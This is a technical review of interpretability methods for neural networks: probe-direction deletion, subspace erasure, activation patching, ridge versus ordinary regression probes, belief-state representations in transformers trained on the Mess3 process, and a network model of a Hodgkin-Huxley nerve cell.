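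A large drop in performance after deleting the direction still shows that the network is sensitive to it, especially if deleting random directions has no such effect. But the direction may also carry other quantities, and the network could fail because it lost those. Edits can also mislead by changing the output through a pathway that is normally dormant.

The example works only because the probe gives the second number no weight. Researchers usually penalise large weights, and a probe trained that way on (y, y) would weight both numbers equally. Its direction would be (1, 1), and deleting that direction would erase both copies of y, leaving (0, 0).

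The problem returns if h = (y, 3y). Researchers often rescale each number to the same spread before training, so the probe again weights both equally in rescaled units, but its weights in the original units are in the ratio 3 to 1. Deleting the direction (3, 1) from (y, 3y) leaves (−0.8y, 2.4y), from which a new probe can recover y perfectly. The class averages differ along (1, 3), so mean projection would have removed y in one step.

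### Erasing the whole subspace

Jiang measures damage as the share of above-chance accuracy that the network loses, so 0 means no damage and 1 means the network does no better than chance. On parity and permutations, deleting the probe's direction reduced above-chance accuracy by between 0 and 4.9% in every architecture.

Jiang then ran INLP, with a limit of 100 directions, and deleted all the directions it found while the network was running. In nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture, the drop was between 0.78 and 0.98. Deleting random subspaces of the same size caused a drop of at most 0.039.

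| Network | Parity: drop | Parity: new probe's accuracy (chance 0.50) | Permutations: drop | Permutations: new probe's accuracy (chance 0.17) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.95 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.19 |
| Mamba | 0.46 | 0.51 | 0.97 | 0.22 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.98 | 0.18 |
| LSTM | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| GRU | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.35 |

An appendix to the same paper reports larger drops on parity from deleting a single direction, 19% for Mamba and 32% for the transformer, which are hard to reconcile with a maximum of 4.9%. The refit result holds whichever figures are right.

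Jiang concludes that the readable representations carry most of the task. For parity and permutations, this was nearly certain in advance, because the erased variable was the network's own answer and the erased layer was the last of the four in every network except some GRUs. Little remains after that layer except the output head, so a network can hardly keep answering correctly once its answer is unreadable there. The small effect of deleting the probe's direction at the same layer is more surprising. The output head was evidently reading the answer largely from other directions.

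The erasures were also often incomplete. In seven of the ten combinations, INLP reached the limit of 100 directions before a new probe's accuracy fell to chance. The LSTMs trained on parity lost nearly all their accuracy even though a new probe could still read the parity 86% of the time. By Jiang's own standard, such a drop doesn't show that the network needs the variable, because the erasure hadn't fully removed it.

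Mamba on parity has the smallest drop in the table, and its four runs varied widely (0.46 ± 0.40). In one of them, INLP needed only 23 directions to bring a new probe's accuracy down to 0.514, and deleting them did not hurt the network's performance. No other finished erasure had so little effect. In this run, the network could do without everything a linear probe can read at that layer, perhaps because the parity survived in a nonlinear form.

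On bracket depth, INLP reached its limit of 100 directions in every network. Deleting 100 random directions out of 128 is itself destructive (0.59 for the transformer), so Jiang also compares deletions of 32 directions. The transformer lost 0.83 when INLP's directions were deleted and 0.04 when random ones were. The two Mamba models lost 0.56 and 0.67, against at most 0.03 for random directions. The LSTM's loss of 0.57 is less impressive because it lost 0.28 with random directions. These results are more informative than those on parity because Jiang deleted the directions at an earlier layer, with more of the network still to run.

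They still don't identify the parts that compute the depth. In the transformer's first layer, all four attention heads spread their attention almost evenly over the preceding brackets, and the MLP extracts the depth from their outputs. No head specialises in counting. Deleting the subspace shows that the network relies on the depth, but only examining the heads and the MLP gives any idea of how the network computes it.

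Jiang also fine-tuned pretrained models whose activations have 768 numbers, and raised the limit to 256 directions. On parity, erasure removed 0.71 ± 0.35 of Pythia-160M's accuracy and 0.89 ± 0.19 of Mamba-130M's, while erasing random subspaces removed about 0.02 and 0.01. But across both tasks, only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance before the limit, and a new probe could still decode parity from Mamba with 64% accuracy. The averages are rough because there were only four runs per model and the results varied widely.

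### Choosing the activation, the direction and the layer

A probe and an edit have to work on the same activation, and a mismatch can be easy to miss in software. A Mamba block returns two vectors, its new output and the residual stream from before that output is added. The stream after the block is the sum of the two, so a researcher who stores only the second vector has the stream from one block earlier. The relative difference between the stored stream and the correct one is 0.31 in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end. In earlier work on pretrained Mamba, Jiang had probed one activation and edited another, and concluded that no layer was sensitive to losing a single direction. With the mismatch fixed, deleting one direction at layer 19 removed 46% of the model's above-chance accuracy on bracket depth.

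Rescaling the activation's numbers before training a probe, as in the (y, 3y) example, can also produce a direction along which the activations hardly vary. Deleting that direction then changes almost nothing, whatever the network uses. For pretrained Mamba on parity, the activations varied no more along the probe's direction than along a random one. Deleting the probe's direction reduced accuracy by 0.02%, while the same model lost 0.89 of its accuracy to subspace erasure. Jiang disregards single-direction results unless the variance along the probe's direction is at least three times the variance along random directions.

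Ties between layers also cause problems. On bracket depth, the small networks' probes reach 100% at two to four consecutive layers, so the "best" layer depends on tiny differences between runs. For the four-layer Mamba, the best layer was layer 2 in two runs and layer 3 in the other two. Deleting the probe's direction lowered accuracy by 12 to 14% at layer 2 and had no effect at layer 3. Averaging the four runs would make the network look erratic even though only the choice of layer differed. Jiang instead uses the earliest layer where probe accuracy is within half a percentage point of the maximum.

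### Where a probe reads best and where a deletion hurts most

With these precautions, Jiang compared probe accuracy with the effect of deleting one direction at every layer of the pretrained models. Like the object-counting vision transformer, they gave different answers to the two measurements. The figures for bracket depth, again as shares of above-chance accuracy, are:

| Model | Best probe layer | Drop there | Layer with the largest drop | Largest drop |
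|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 11 | 18.6% | 7 | 30.2% ± 19.0 |
| Pythia-410M | 22 | 3.8% | 9 | 21.2% ± 23.0 |
| Mamba-130M | 23 | 0.7% | 19 | 46.3% ± 19.9 |

The result is clearest for Mamba, where the probe improves over the last four layers while the drop shrinks from 46% to less than 1%. For Pythia-160M, the gap partly reflects a near-tie, since the probe is close to its ceiling from layer 6 onward. Jiang's rule for ties would put the readable layer between 6 and 10, depending on the run, a range that includes layer 7. In Pythia-410M, the largest drop is smaller than its spread across runs.

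The disagreement is also limited to bracket depth. On parity, Pythia-160M's two peaks were both at the last layer, and in Mamba, deleting the probe's direction did not stand out from deleting random directions at any layer. All of these results come from deleting a single direction, so they measure how sensitive a layer is to losing that direction but don't show whether the network needs the variable there.

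Whole-state patching can succeed where deletion has no visible effect. At layer 22 of Mamba, replacing the activation at one position with the one from another run recovered 97.5% of the difference in answer scores on parity, although deleting the probe's direction had almost no effect at any layer. A high figure is expected with only one layer left to run. It shows that the activation is nearly enough to determine the answer, which is compatible with many redundant directions carrying that answer.

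### A negative result without a refit

Rodrigues and Kang (2026) drew the kind of conclusion that Jiang warns against in *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) is a 27-million-parameter network that solves puzzles by repeatedly updating two internal states, a fast "low-level" one and a slow "high-level" one. On Sudoku, linear probes on the high-level state predicted with about 88% accuracy whether a cell's digit clashed with another in its row, column or box.

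Some of the other probes are less impressive than their accuracies suggest. A probe for whether HRM had filled a cell correctly scored 82.5%, but HRM fills about 82% of cells correctly, so always guessing "correct" would do about as well unless the examples were balanced. A probe for whether a path through a maze was valid scored 95.7%, but about 93% of HRM's paths are valid.

Rodrigues and Kang then deleted the probes' directions one at a time. This had a small effect on Sudoku and mazes, about the same as deleting random directions, so they concluded that the probes' directions are "not causally privileged" in HRM's computation.

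They report no probes refitted after the deletion, so we can't tell whether HRM does not use the clash variables or relies on them heavily and reads them from other directions. The second is a serious possibility, because their probes for the same Sudoku variable pointed in noticeably different directions when trained with different random seeds, with an average cosine of about 0.71. Deleting one of two such directions leaves the other with √(1 − 0.71²) ≈ 0.70 of its length, so a new probe might well have recovered the variable.

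The study shows that HRM tolerates the loss of any one of the directions tested. It also shows that the high-level state matters as a whole, since setting it to zero at every step lowered cell accuracy on Sudoku by 19.3 points. To find out whether HRM needs the clash variables, a researcher would have to erase them until newly trained probes can no longer detect them, then compare the drop in accuracy with the drop from erasing random subspaces of the same size.

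Rodrigues and Kang also argue that HRM's computation is distributed across its activations. To support this, they use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a model that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Removing the 50 most active directions lowered Sudoku accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for 50 random ones.

This equality probably comes from how the test was run. Of the 2,048 directions in the dictionary, 1,799 are active less than 0.1% of the time or never. If the random sets came from the whole dictionary, about 44 of every 50 directions in them did almost nothing to begin with. Both edits also replace the activation with the SAE's imperfect reconstruction, while the baseline is a run without the SAE, so the reconstruction error may account for most of both drops. In an HRM trained with a different gradient method, the two drops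 were 29.64 and 29.63 points, which would be an odd coincidence if the removed directions were responsible.

### Telling two algorithms apart

Probing and patching can support stronger conclusions when researchers work out in advance what results each candidate algorithm would produce. In *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, Li, Guo and Andreas (2025) did this for permutations. They trained Pythia models and GPT-2 to track the order of three or five objects through 100 rearrangements, and found patterns that matched two algorithms.

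The associative algorithm works because rearrangements can be combined in any grouping as long as their order stays the same, so abcd = (ab)(cd). In the first layer, each position combines its own rearrangement with the previous one. The second layer combines pairs into fours, and after l layers each position holds the combined effect of the last 2^l rearrangements. Seven layers are enough for 100 rearrangements, because 2^7 = 128.

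In the parity-associative algorithm, early layers compute only the parity of the current order, meaning whether producing it takes an odd or an even number of swaps. The network then works out the rest by combining longer and longer stretches of the input, as in the associative algorithm.

With either algorithm, each further layer should double the length of sequence on which a probe for the current order succeeds. Only the parity-associative algorithm makes parity readable at every position within a few layers, even for long sequences whose full order the network has not yet computed.

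For the patching test, Li and colleagues changed the first rearrangement in a sequence, then restored the original activations for the first t positions at one layer. Under the associative algorithm, the effect of the first rearrangement spreads towards the end of the sequence in steps that double in length with each layer, so the deeper the layer, the more positions they have to restore to recover the original answer.

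Under the parity-associative algorithm, the result of patching also depends on whether the change to the input altered the parity. If it did, the model has computed the wrong parity at all later positions by the end of the first few layers, and restoring part of the sequence can't fully repair the answer. If the parity stayed the same, the pattern looks like that of the associative algorithm. Averaged over both kinds of change, patching in a region of the middle layers restores about half of the original answer's probability.

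The trained models fell into these two groups, and the probing and patching patterns always agreed on which group a model belonged to. Sometimes two models fell into different groups even though they differed only in the order of their training data. The attention heads also fit this division, since only the parity-associative models had early heads that concentrated on rearrangements of odd parity. These models also learned parity before they learned the full order, and on sequences longer than those in training, they still got the parity right after they began to get the order wrong.

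In some associative models, a probe could read the order, but a linear probe could not read its parity at any layer. This is possible even though the order determines the parity. Suppose the six orders of three objects lie at the corners of a hexagon, with odd and even alternating. A six-way linear probe can pick out each corner, but no straight line separates the odd corners from the even ones.

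Li and colleagues also looked for two other algorithms and found no sign of either. The first applies one rearrangement per layer, so Pythia-160M, which has 12 layers, could not have used it for 100 rearrangements. The second finds the answer in a fixed number of layers, however long the sequence is. Such a method exists in theory for three objects, so its absence is a finding about what these models learned.

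This evidence avoids the weakness of single-direction deletion because the patches replace whole activations and the conclusion rests on a pattern across many layers and positions. But Li and colleagues stress that matching an algorithm's pattern is necessary, not sufficient, for a model to be using that algorithm. Their tests show roughly how many rearrangements each position has combined by each layer, but not which heads fetch the earlier result or how a layer multiplies two rearrangements together.

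The gap is widest for the parity-associative algorithm. Li and colleagues deliberately leave its combining step vague, and different training runs appear to represent the non-parity part differently. For three objects, they found that the representations of the six possible orders form a triangular prism near the final layer, with parity along one axis and three clusters around it. This shows how the network represents the answer, but not how it combines two partial results to reach the right corner of the prism.

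## A hidden Markov process: a belief state recovered by a direction the network ignores

In the parity and permutation tasks, the input determines the state at every step. In a hidden Markov process, the state can only be estimated, and the best possible estimate is a probability for each state. Mess3 is a small hidden Markov process for which researchers can calculate this estimate exactly. A linear probe recovers the estimate almost perfectly from the activations of a transformer trained on Mess3, but editing the activations along the probe's directions hardly changes the network's output. Other researchers trained smaller, one-layer transformers on Mess3 and found from their weights that attention computes a cruder estimate, which a later component corrects.

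### Mess3 and its belief states

Mess3 has three hidden states, A, B and C, and three visible tokens, a, b and c. At each step it moves to each of the other two states with probability x, and stays where it is with probability 1 − 2x. It then emits the token matching its new state with probability α, and each of the other two tokens with probability (1 − α)/2.

The belief state is the probability of each hidden state given the tokens so far. It contains everything in those tokens that helps to predict later ones. Bayes's rule updates a belief η when token z arrives:

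η′ = ηT⁽ᶻ⁾ / (ηT⁽ᶻ⁾**1**)

T⁽ᶻ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of moving from one state to another and emitting z. The denominator is the sum of the three numbers in ηT⁽ᶻ⁾, so the new beliefs add up to 1.

Take x = 0.15 and α = 0.6. Before any token arrives, each state has probability 1/3. After the token a, the belief is (0.6, 0.2, 0.2). Suppose the next token is b.

1. The process may have moved. The probability of A becomes 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.15 × 0.2 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.48, and the probabilities of B and C become 0.26 each.

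2. State B emits b with probability 0.6 and the others with probability 0.2. Multiplying gives 0.096, 0.156 and 0.052.

3. These add up to 0.304. Dividing by that gives the new belief, (0.316, 0.513, 0.171).

Every belief is a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about a different state. The beliefs reached from all possible sequences form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

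With these settings, the probability that Mess3's next token is a equals 0.26 + 0.22 × (the belief in A), and the same formula relates b to B and c to C. The next-token probabilities are therefore the beliefs rescaled and shifted. Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* that no linear probe can show which of the two a network represents.

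### Reading the triangle from a transformer

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a small transformer to predict the next token in Mess3 sequences. They then fitted a linear regression from the final residual stream, a vector of 64 numbers, to the exact belief. The regression identified a plane in which the activations reproduced the fractal.

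Their controls make it unlikely that the regression produced this pattern by itself. A fit on 20% of the data worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the regression mapped everything to the centre of the triangle. The fractal also appeared gradually over training, as the regression error fell.

The comparison across training matters because probes can recover beliefs surprisingly well from an untrained network. In *Markovian Circuit Tracing*, Abdullah X (2026) trained two-layer transformers on processes with four hidden states and six tokens. Probes recovered beliefs about as well from untrained networks as from trained ones, and a probe given only the last four tokens did at least as well as the probes on either kind of network.

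Shai and colleagues also used a process in which different beliefs can give the same next-token probabilities. The final layer did not represent the beliefs well, but a regression on the activations of all layers together recovered them. Distances between the recovered points matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95) far better than they matched distances between next-token probabilities (R² = 0.31). This is stronger evidence than Mess3 provided that transformers retain more than the next prediction. But someone had built a transformer by hand that solves the task perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly, so the task does not require a linear representation.

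Shai and colleagues state that they did not test whether the network uses these representations for Bayesian updating. In *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling*, Farrugia-Roberts (2026) trained a Mess3 transformer for 100 million steps, 100 times as long as in the original experiment. The probe's error fell for roughly the first 30 million steps, rose again and then began to level off. This is a single run, but it suggests that the network may settle on a nearby quantity that it can compute instead of the exact Bayesian belief, which a network of fixed size cannot compute.

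### A near-perfect probe with almost no effect

In *Pretty Linear Liars*, Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026) ran a causal test on the transformer that Shai's group had trained. They listed every sequence of one to eight tokens, stored the activation at the final normalisation step and fitted probes for the exact belief. To move the network from one belief to another, they made the smallest edit that changed the probe's reading by the required amount. They then calculated the intervention loss, which is the mean squared difference between the network's next-token probabilities and those the new belief implies.

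Their second test used Llama-2-7B, an open language model, and the birth years of 8,000 people. Each prompt gave a name and ended with "was born in 19", so the next digit was the decade. At layer 8, they swapped the coordinate along one direction between the activations for two people, then checked whether the model's prediction for the first person changed to the second person's decade.

They compared three ways of choosing directions. Ordinary least squares minimises the probe's squared error. Ridge regression adds a penalty to that error, λ times the sum of the squared weights. They fitted ridge probes for a range of λ and kept the one with the lowest intervention loss. The third method, distributed alignment search (DAS), optimises the effect of an interchange and served as the causal reference.

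| | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mess3, ordinary regression | 0.000095 | 0.214 | 0.000000012 | 89.8° |
| Mess3, ridge (λ = 0.1) | 0.0040 | 0.00195 | 5.10 | 28.9° |
| Mess3, DAS | 0.0032 | 0.00188 | 9.72 | 0° |
| Llama, ordinary regression | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Llama, ridge (λ = 10,000) | 0.251 | 7.07 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
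| Llama, DAS | 0.689 | 6.42 | 8.28 | 0° |

DAS does not fit a probe, so its probe loss is that of a linear readout fitted afterwards within its subspace. For Mess3, the angle is the larger of the two angles between the planes.

On Mess3, the ordinary probe reads beliefs about 40 times more accurately than the ridge probe, but its intervention loss is about 100 times higher. On Llama, the loss without any edit is 13.7.

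Even the successful Llama edits remove only part of the error. If we take square roots, the typical error falls from 3.7 decades to 2.7 with ridge and 2.5 with DAS. The study does not report an interchange of the whole activation, so it's unclear how much of the remaining error any single direction could have removed.

### Why ordinary regression favours quiet directions

The principal directions of the activations are perpendicular directions chosen so that the coordinates along them are uncorrelated across the dataset. The regression therefore splits into a separate problem for each direction.

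Let zⱼ be the coordinate of example j along one direction and fⱼ its target value, both with their averages subtracted. The weight w on that direction minimises

Σⱼ(wzⱼ − fⱼ)² + λw².

Setting the derivative with respect to w to zero gives wΣzⱼ² + λw = Σzⱼfⱼ. Dividing by the number of examples n gives

w = cov / (σ² + λ/n),

where cov is the covariance between the coordinate and the target, and σ² is the variance along the direction. Ordinary regression has λ = 0, so it divides by σ² alone. A direction along which the activations hardly vary can then get an enormous weight from a tiny covariance.

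Suppose the target has a standard deviation of 1. Along a high-variance direction, the activations have a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.9 with the target. Their covariance with the target is 1.8, so the probe's weight is 1.8/4 = 0.45. Along a low-variance direction, the standard deviation is 0.001 and the correlation is 0.01, so the weight is 0.00001/0.000001 = 10. The probe therefore points almost exactly along the low-variance direction, even though that direction explains only 0.01% of the target's variance and the high-variance direction explains 81%.

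The smallest edit that raises this probe's reading by 1 moves the activation by 0.1 along the quiet direction and 0.0045 along the loud one. When the target rises by 1, the loud coordinate rises by 1.8 on average. If later layers read the loud direction, the edit barely changes what they read. A penalty of λ/n = 0.01 reduces the quiet weight from 10 to 0.001 and leaves the loud weight at 0.45, so the smallest such edit then moves the loud coordinate by about 2.2.

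Sampling noise is enough to cause the problem. Even if a direction is unrelated to the target, its sample covariance with the target is typically about σσ_f/√n, where σ_f is the target's standard deviation. The ordinary weight is then about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks. In Llama, 3,976 of the 4,096 principal directions had covariances within three standard errors of zero. Chance alone would put only about 11 outside that range, and 120 were outside it, so roughly a hundred directions probably have a real relationship with birth year.

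The Mess3 probe cannot have picked up sampling noise, because it was fitted to every possible sequence. Yet 91.5% of its squared weight lies on one direction with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸. Emneby and colleagues don't claim to know where that direction's covariance comes from. Its standard deviation, about a billionth, is smaller than 32-bit arithmetic can resolve for numbers near 1, so rounding error is a likely source.

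The architecture also explains part of the Mess3 result. Only the unembedding follows the edited activation, and it produces three scores. The probabilities depend only on the differences between these scores, so at most two of the 64 dimensions can affect the output. Those two dimensions determine the logarithms of the probabilities, whereas beliefs are linear in the probabilities. A linear readout from the two dimensions alone should therefore give a distorted triangle, and both the ridge and DAS reconstructions were visibly distorted. An ordinary probe can use the other 62 dimensions to help remove the distortion, but editing them does not change the output.

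Directions that seem to have no effect individually might still have one in combination. To check, Emneby and colleagues ran DAS within the directions that had the largest ordinary weights. They used seven directions on Mess3, which held over 99.9% of the squared weight, and 100 on Llama, which held 34.8%. DAS found no direction within either set that changed the output.

### Held-out accuracy and the choice of penalty

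Testing on held-out data exposed the bad probe in Llama but not in Mess3. When Emneby and colleagues fitted the Llama probes on 80% of the people, the ordinary probe's loss was 0.05 on those people and 0.38 on the rest, while the ridge probe's loss rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. On held-out Mess3 sequences, the ordinary probe's loss was 0.00043, far better than the ridge probe's 0.0049, yet edits made with the ordinary probe still had almost no effect. A held-out test penalises only correlations that fail to recur in new data, so a probe can pass by relying on a correlation that recurs reliably but that later layers never use.

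*RAPTOR* (2026) trains penalised classifiers for steering and chooses the penalty λ by accuracy on validation data. On Mess3, choosing λ by held-out accuracy would have favoured the useless probe. *Molecules Meet Language* (2026) uses ordinary regression for steering because a ridge penalty may shrink or rotate the direction, but in the two cases here the rotation made the edits work.

Choosing the direction with the highest variance would not work either. In Llama, the top principal direction has a variance of 25,570, but the ridge probe gives it little weight. The best ridge direction has a variance of 3.83. As the ridge penalty λ grows, the probe's weight vector w becomes proportional to the covariance between the activations and the target, so a high-variance direction uncorrelated with the target gets no weight.

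The derivation proves that ordinary regression is prone to this failure, but not that ridge regression finds the directions a network uses. The evidence for ridge regression comes from one small transformer and one property in one language model. Those experiments also used intervention results to choose λ, so the ridge probe was not found by decoding alone. The theory covers regression on continuous targets, but most probes in practice are classifiers.

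### Directions that read and directions that vary

Neuroscientists had encountered a closely related problem with brain recordings. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes a filter, the weights that best recover a variable from the measurements, from a pattern, the direction in which the measurements change as the variable changes. A filter also has to cancel noise, so it can put large weights on measurements that contain no signal.

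In their example, two conditions have average measurements of (1.5, 0) and (−1.5, 0). The second measurement doesn't distinguish the conditions on its own, but its noise is correlated with the noise in the first. The best linear classifier gives it twice the weight of the first, with weights proportional to (1, 2). Including it raises the correlation between the classifier's output and the condition from 0.83 to 0.92.

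For one variable, multiplying the filter by the covariance matrix of the measurements gives the pattern, a ∝ Σw. The noise in the example has variances of 1.02 and 0.15 and a covariance of −0.30. Multiplying the noise covariance matrix by the filter (1, 2) gives (1.02 − 0.60, −0.30 + 0.30) = (0.42, 0), which correctly points along the first measurement. Including the difference between the conditions in the matrix changes only the length of this vector.

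A probe's weights and its pattern can point in very different directions in language models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* compares the two for its 150 probes. The median cosine between them was 0.30 for one model and 0.23 for the other. The pattern was almost identical to the difference between class averages, with a median cosine of 0.99. It was also more stable than the weights when the researchers refitted the probes on different subsets of questions.

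For ordinary regression, the pattern is the covariance of each activation with the target, which is also the direction ridge regression approaches as λ grows. So even the inert Mess3 probe has a pattern along high-variance directions, and a researcher could edit along that pattern without training another probe. Emneby and colleagues did not test this edit separately, but their largest ridge penalties come close to it.

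The pattern is not necessarily the best direction to edit. In Llama, the ridge direction moved closer to the DAS direction as λ grew, then away from it again. On Mess3, the angle between the two directions did not grow at large λ, but the intervention loss still rose. This is probably because a stronger penalty shrinks the probe's weights, so changing its reading by the same amount takes a longer edit.

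Balcells and colleagues fitted the regression from beliefs to activations, rather than from activations to beliefs, so they steered along something close to the pattern from the start. They gave six open language models sequences of 20,000 tokens from 40 hidden Markov processes, including ten versions of Mess3. Linear probes recovered the beliefs with a best-layer R² of 0.83 to 0.99. Substituting another belief at the last ten positions moved the models' predictions towards those the new belief implied, most reliably in the last third of the layers. Substituting a random belief did not produce that shift.

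Next-token probabilities are part of the belief, so those edits may have worked only by changing the model's current prediction. To check this, the researchers also changed beliefs in ways that left the next-token probabilities the same. Probes could detect the change in later layers, but the researchers did not determine whether the change affects predictions beyond the next token.

### From a probe's prediction to an edit's effect

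Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, give an exact formula for how far a probe can mislead. Their probes use an activation H to predict the model's own output F(H), such as the log-probability of the right answer. An edit adds Δ(H) to H.

The probe's prediction, ρ, is its slope multiplied by the average amount the edit moves the coordinate that the probe reads. The actual effect of a small edit, averaged over prompts, is α = E[Δ(H)ᵀ∇F(H)]. (This α is unrelated to the Mess3 setting.) The gradient ∇F(H) gives the output's sensitivity to each number in the activation, and one backward pass through the network computes it. The identity is

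ρ − α = Stein residual + omitted-variable term − edit-gradient covariance.

The Stein residual comes from curvature. Suppose the output is 0 when the activation is −1 and 1 when the activation is +1, and is flat near both values. A line through the two points has a slope of 0.5, but a small edit to the activation at either point doesn't change the output.

The omitted-variable term arises when other numbers normally change along with the one the probe reads. If two numbers are equal, as in Jiang's example, and the output equals the second, a probe on the first predicts that raising it by 1 will raise the output by 1, but the output won't change. The inert Mess3 probe seems to be a case of this. When beliefs change naturally, the loud directions change with the probe's reading, but the edit moves almost only the quiet ones.

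The edit-gradient covariance matters when the size of the edit varies between prompts, as it does in ablation. Suppose a feature has value 1 on half the prompts and 0 on the others, and the output's sensitivity to it is 2 on the first half and 0 on the second. Removing the feature changes it by −0.5 on average, and the average sensitivity is 1, so multiplying the averages gives an effect of −0.5. The true average effect is −1, because all the changes fall on the sensitive prompts. The covariance is zero for steering with a fixed vector.

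Guo and colleagues applied the identity to sparse autoencoder features in four language models. For steering, the median effect of a small edit was only 2.8% to 4.6% of what the probe's slope implied. The Stein residual and the omitted-variable term were each comparable in size to the slope. They also removed single features. When removing a feature had an effect, the gradient predicted its direction 91% to 97% of the time, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probes did badly partly because they read only the last token, and many of the features were active only at earlier tokens.

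The gradient describes the effect of small edits. For most features, it stopped being a good guide when the steering edit was five times the feature's largest observed activation. In the switch example, the gradient is zero at both points, but an edit of length 2 flips the output.

### How attention builds an approximate belief

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025) worked out much of what a one-layer transformer does with Mess3. An exact Bayesian update needs the previous belief, so it must proceed token by token. An attention head in the first layer can't do this because it processes all positions at once, adding up vectors that each depend on a single earlier token and its position.

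They therefore asked what belief a sum of this kind could produce. It starts from equal probabilities, π = (1/3, 1/3, 1/3), and adds a separate correction for each token:

r = π + Σₙ (1 − 3x)ⁿ (b(zₙ) − π).

Here zₙ is the token n places back, and b(zₙ) is the belief based on that token alone. Each step of Mess3 multiplies any difference between a belief and π by 1 − 3x, so older tokens contribute less.

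For the sequence a, b with x = 0.15 and α = 0.6, the current b contributes (−0.133, 0.267, −0.133), and the earlier a contributes 0.55 × (0.267, −0.133, −0.133) = (0.147, −0.073, −0.073). Adding both to π gives (0.347, 0.527, 0.127), which is close to the exact belief, (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). The two differ because the sum adds a separate contribution for each token, while Bayes's rule multiplies the tokens' evidence together.

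The trained network closely matched this calculation. Its attention weights depended almost entirely on distance, and with each further step back the weight fell to about 1 − 3x times the previous one. The value vectors, which the head adds to the stream, formed three clusters, one per token, pointing to the corners of a triangle. After attention, the activations formed a fractal that resembled the one the formula predicts and differed clearly from the fractal of exact beliefs.

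The theory also predicted that one attention head would not be enough when x is above 1/3. In that range the factor 1 − 3x is negative, so a token's influence changes sign at every step, but a head cannot assign negative attention. At x = 0.5, a network with one head did fail to form the correct triangle and predicted worse. A network with two heads succeeded, with the heads' value vectors pointing in opposite directions. This is stronger evidence than the resemblance between fractals, because the theory specified in advance when one head would fail and how a second could fix the problem.

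After the head, the MLP has to turn the approximate belief into the exact one, using only the activation at its own position. In the example, it must change (0.347, 0.527, 0.127) to (0.316, 0.513, 0.171). In the simple case where the hidden state never changes (x = 0), the approximate belief would be a linear function of how often each token had appeared. Multiplying each entry by a constant, exponentiating and rescaling the results to add up to 1 would then give the exact belief. With x above 0, the correction is more complicated. Piotrowski and colleagues describe it as a smooth stretching and squeezing of the triangle, but did not work out the function or how the MLP's units compute it.

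A probe on the final layer could not have revealed any of these steps, because by then the activations match the exact beliefs. Shai and colleagues mention that recurrent networks trained on the same processes also represent the belief triangle, although they can update their beliefs one token at a time. So very different computations can produce the same final readout. A probe for the exact belief just after attention would probably have shown a larger error, but it would not have identified the approximate belief or the attention weights that produce it.

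This account does not yet extend to the network in which the probe's edits failed. That network has four layers and was trained with α = 0.85 and x = 0.05, but the formula best matches the activations after attention when α is between 0.2 and 0.6. At α = 0.85, the formula gives state A an approximate "probability" of 1.29 after only two a's in a row. How four layers compute the belief in that setting remains open.

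## A simulated nerve cell: the right hidden state with the wrong law of motion

A Mess3 transformer's final activations can match the exact beliefs without showing how the network updates them. In *Retracing Hodgkin and Huxley*, Zang, Hao and Cai (2026) tested separately whether they could recover a simulated nerve cell's hidden state and whether the recovered state changed over time as the cell's did. They trained networks to predict the cell's electrical responses and recovered the hidden state from the networks' activations with an R² of about 0.99. But the fastest part of the recovered state mostly did not change as it did in the cell.

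### The cell and its equations

A nerve cell has a voltage across its membrane, and ions carry charge across the membrane through channels that open and close. *A quantitative description of membrane current and its application to conduction* (Hodgkin and Huxley, 1952) modelled this in the squid's giant nerve fibre with the voltage V and three gate variables, m, h and n, each between 0 and 1.

EPFL's *Hodgkin-Huxley Model*, an online textbook chapter, describes how the gates produce a spike. The sodium channels' conductance is proportional to m³h and the potassium channels' to n⁴. When the voltage rises, m rises quickly and sodium flows in, which pushes the voltage higher. The variables h and n change more slowly. As h falls, the sodium channels shut, and as n rises, potassium flows out, which brings the voltage back down.

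Each gate x follows the same law:

dx/dt = (x∞(V) − x) / τ(V).

The gate moves towards a target x∞ that depends on the voltage. The time constant τ is the time the gate takes to cover about 63% of the distance to that target if the voltage stays fixed. The rate formulas in Florida State University's *The Hodgkin-Huxley Model* (2023) give time constants of about 0.24 milliseconds for m, 5.5 for n and 8.5 for h at −65 millivolts, the usual resting voltage.

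Experimenters record from such a cell in two ways, neither of which shows the gates. In current clamp, they inject a chosen current and measure the voltage, which is free to spike. In voltage clamp, they hold the voltage at chosen levels and measure the current that flows.

Hodgkin and Huxley fitted their equations to voltage-clamp records alone and then used them to predict the shape and speed of spikes. They still warned that this success was "no evidence in favour of the mechanism" they had in mind, because very different equations would probably have predicted the spikes equally well.

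### What the network was given

Zang and colleagues simulated 2,600 recordings with these equations. The network received 15 milliseconds of current and voltage, plus the current to be injected or the voltage to be imposed over the next 20 milliseconds, and had to predict the cell's response. Neither training nor model selection used the number of gates, their values or their equations.

The model includes some physics. An encoder turns the recorded history into K numbers between 0 and 1, the latent state z. Each number moves towards a voltage-dependent target, as a gate does, and a formula of the same general form as Hodgkin and Huxley's turns z and V into a current. The network learns the targets, time constants and exponents. With three latent numbers and at least two current terms, the model could in principle reproduce the true equations closely.

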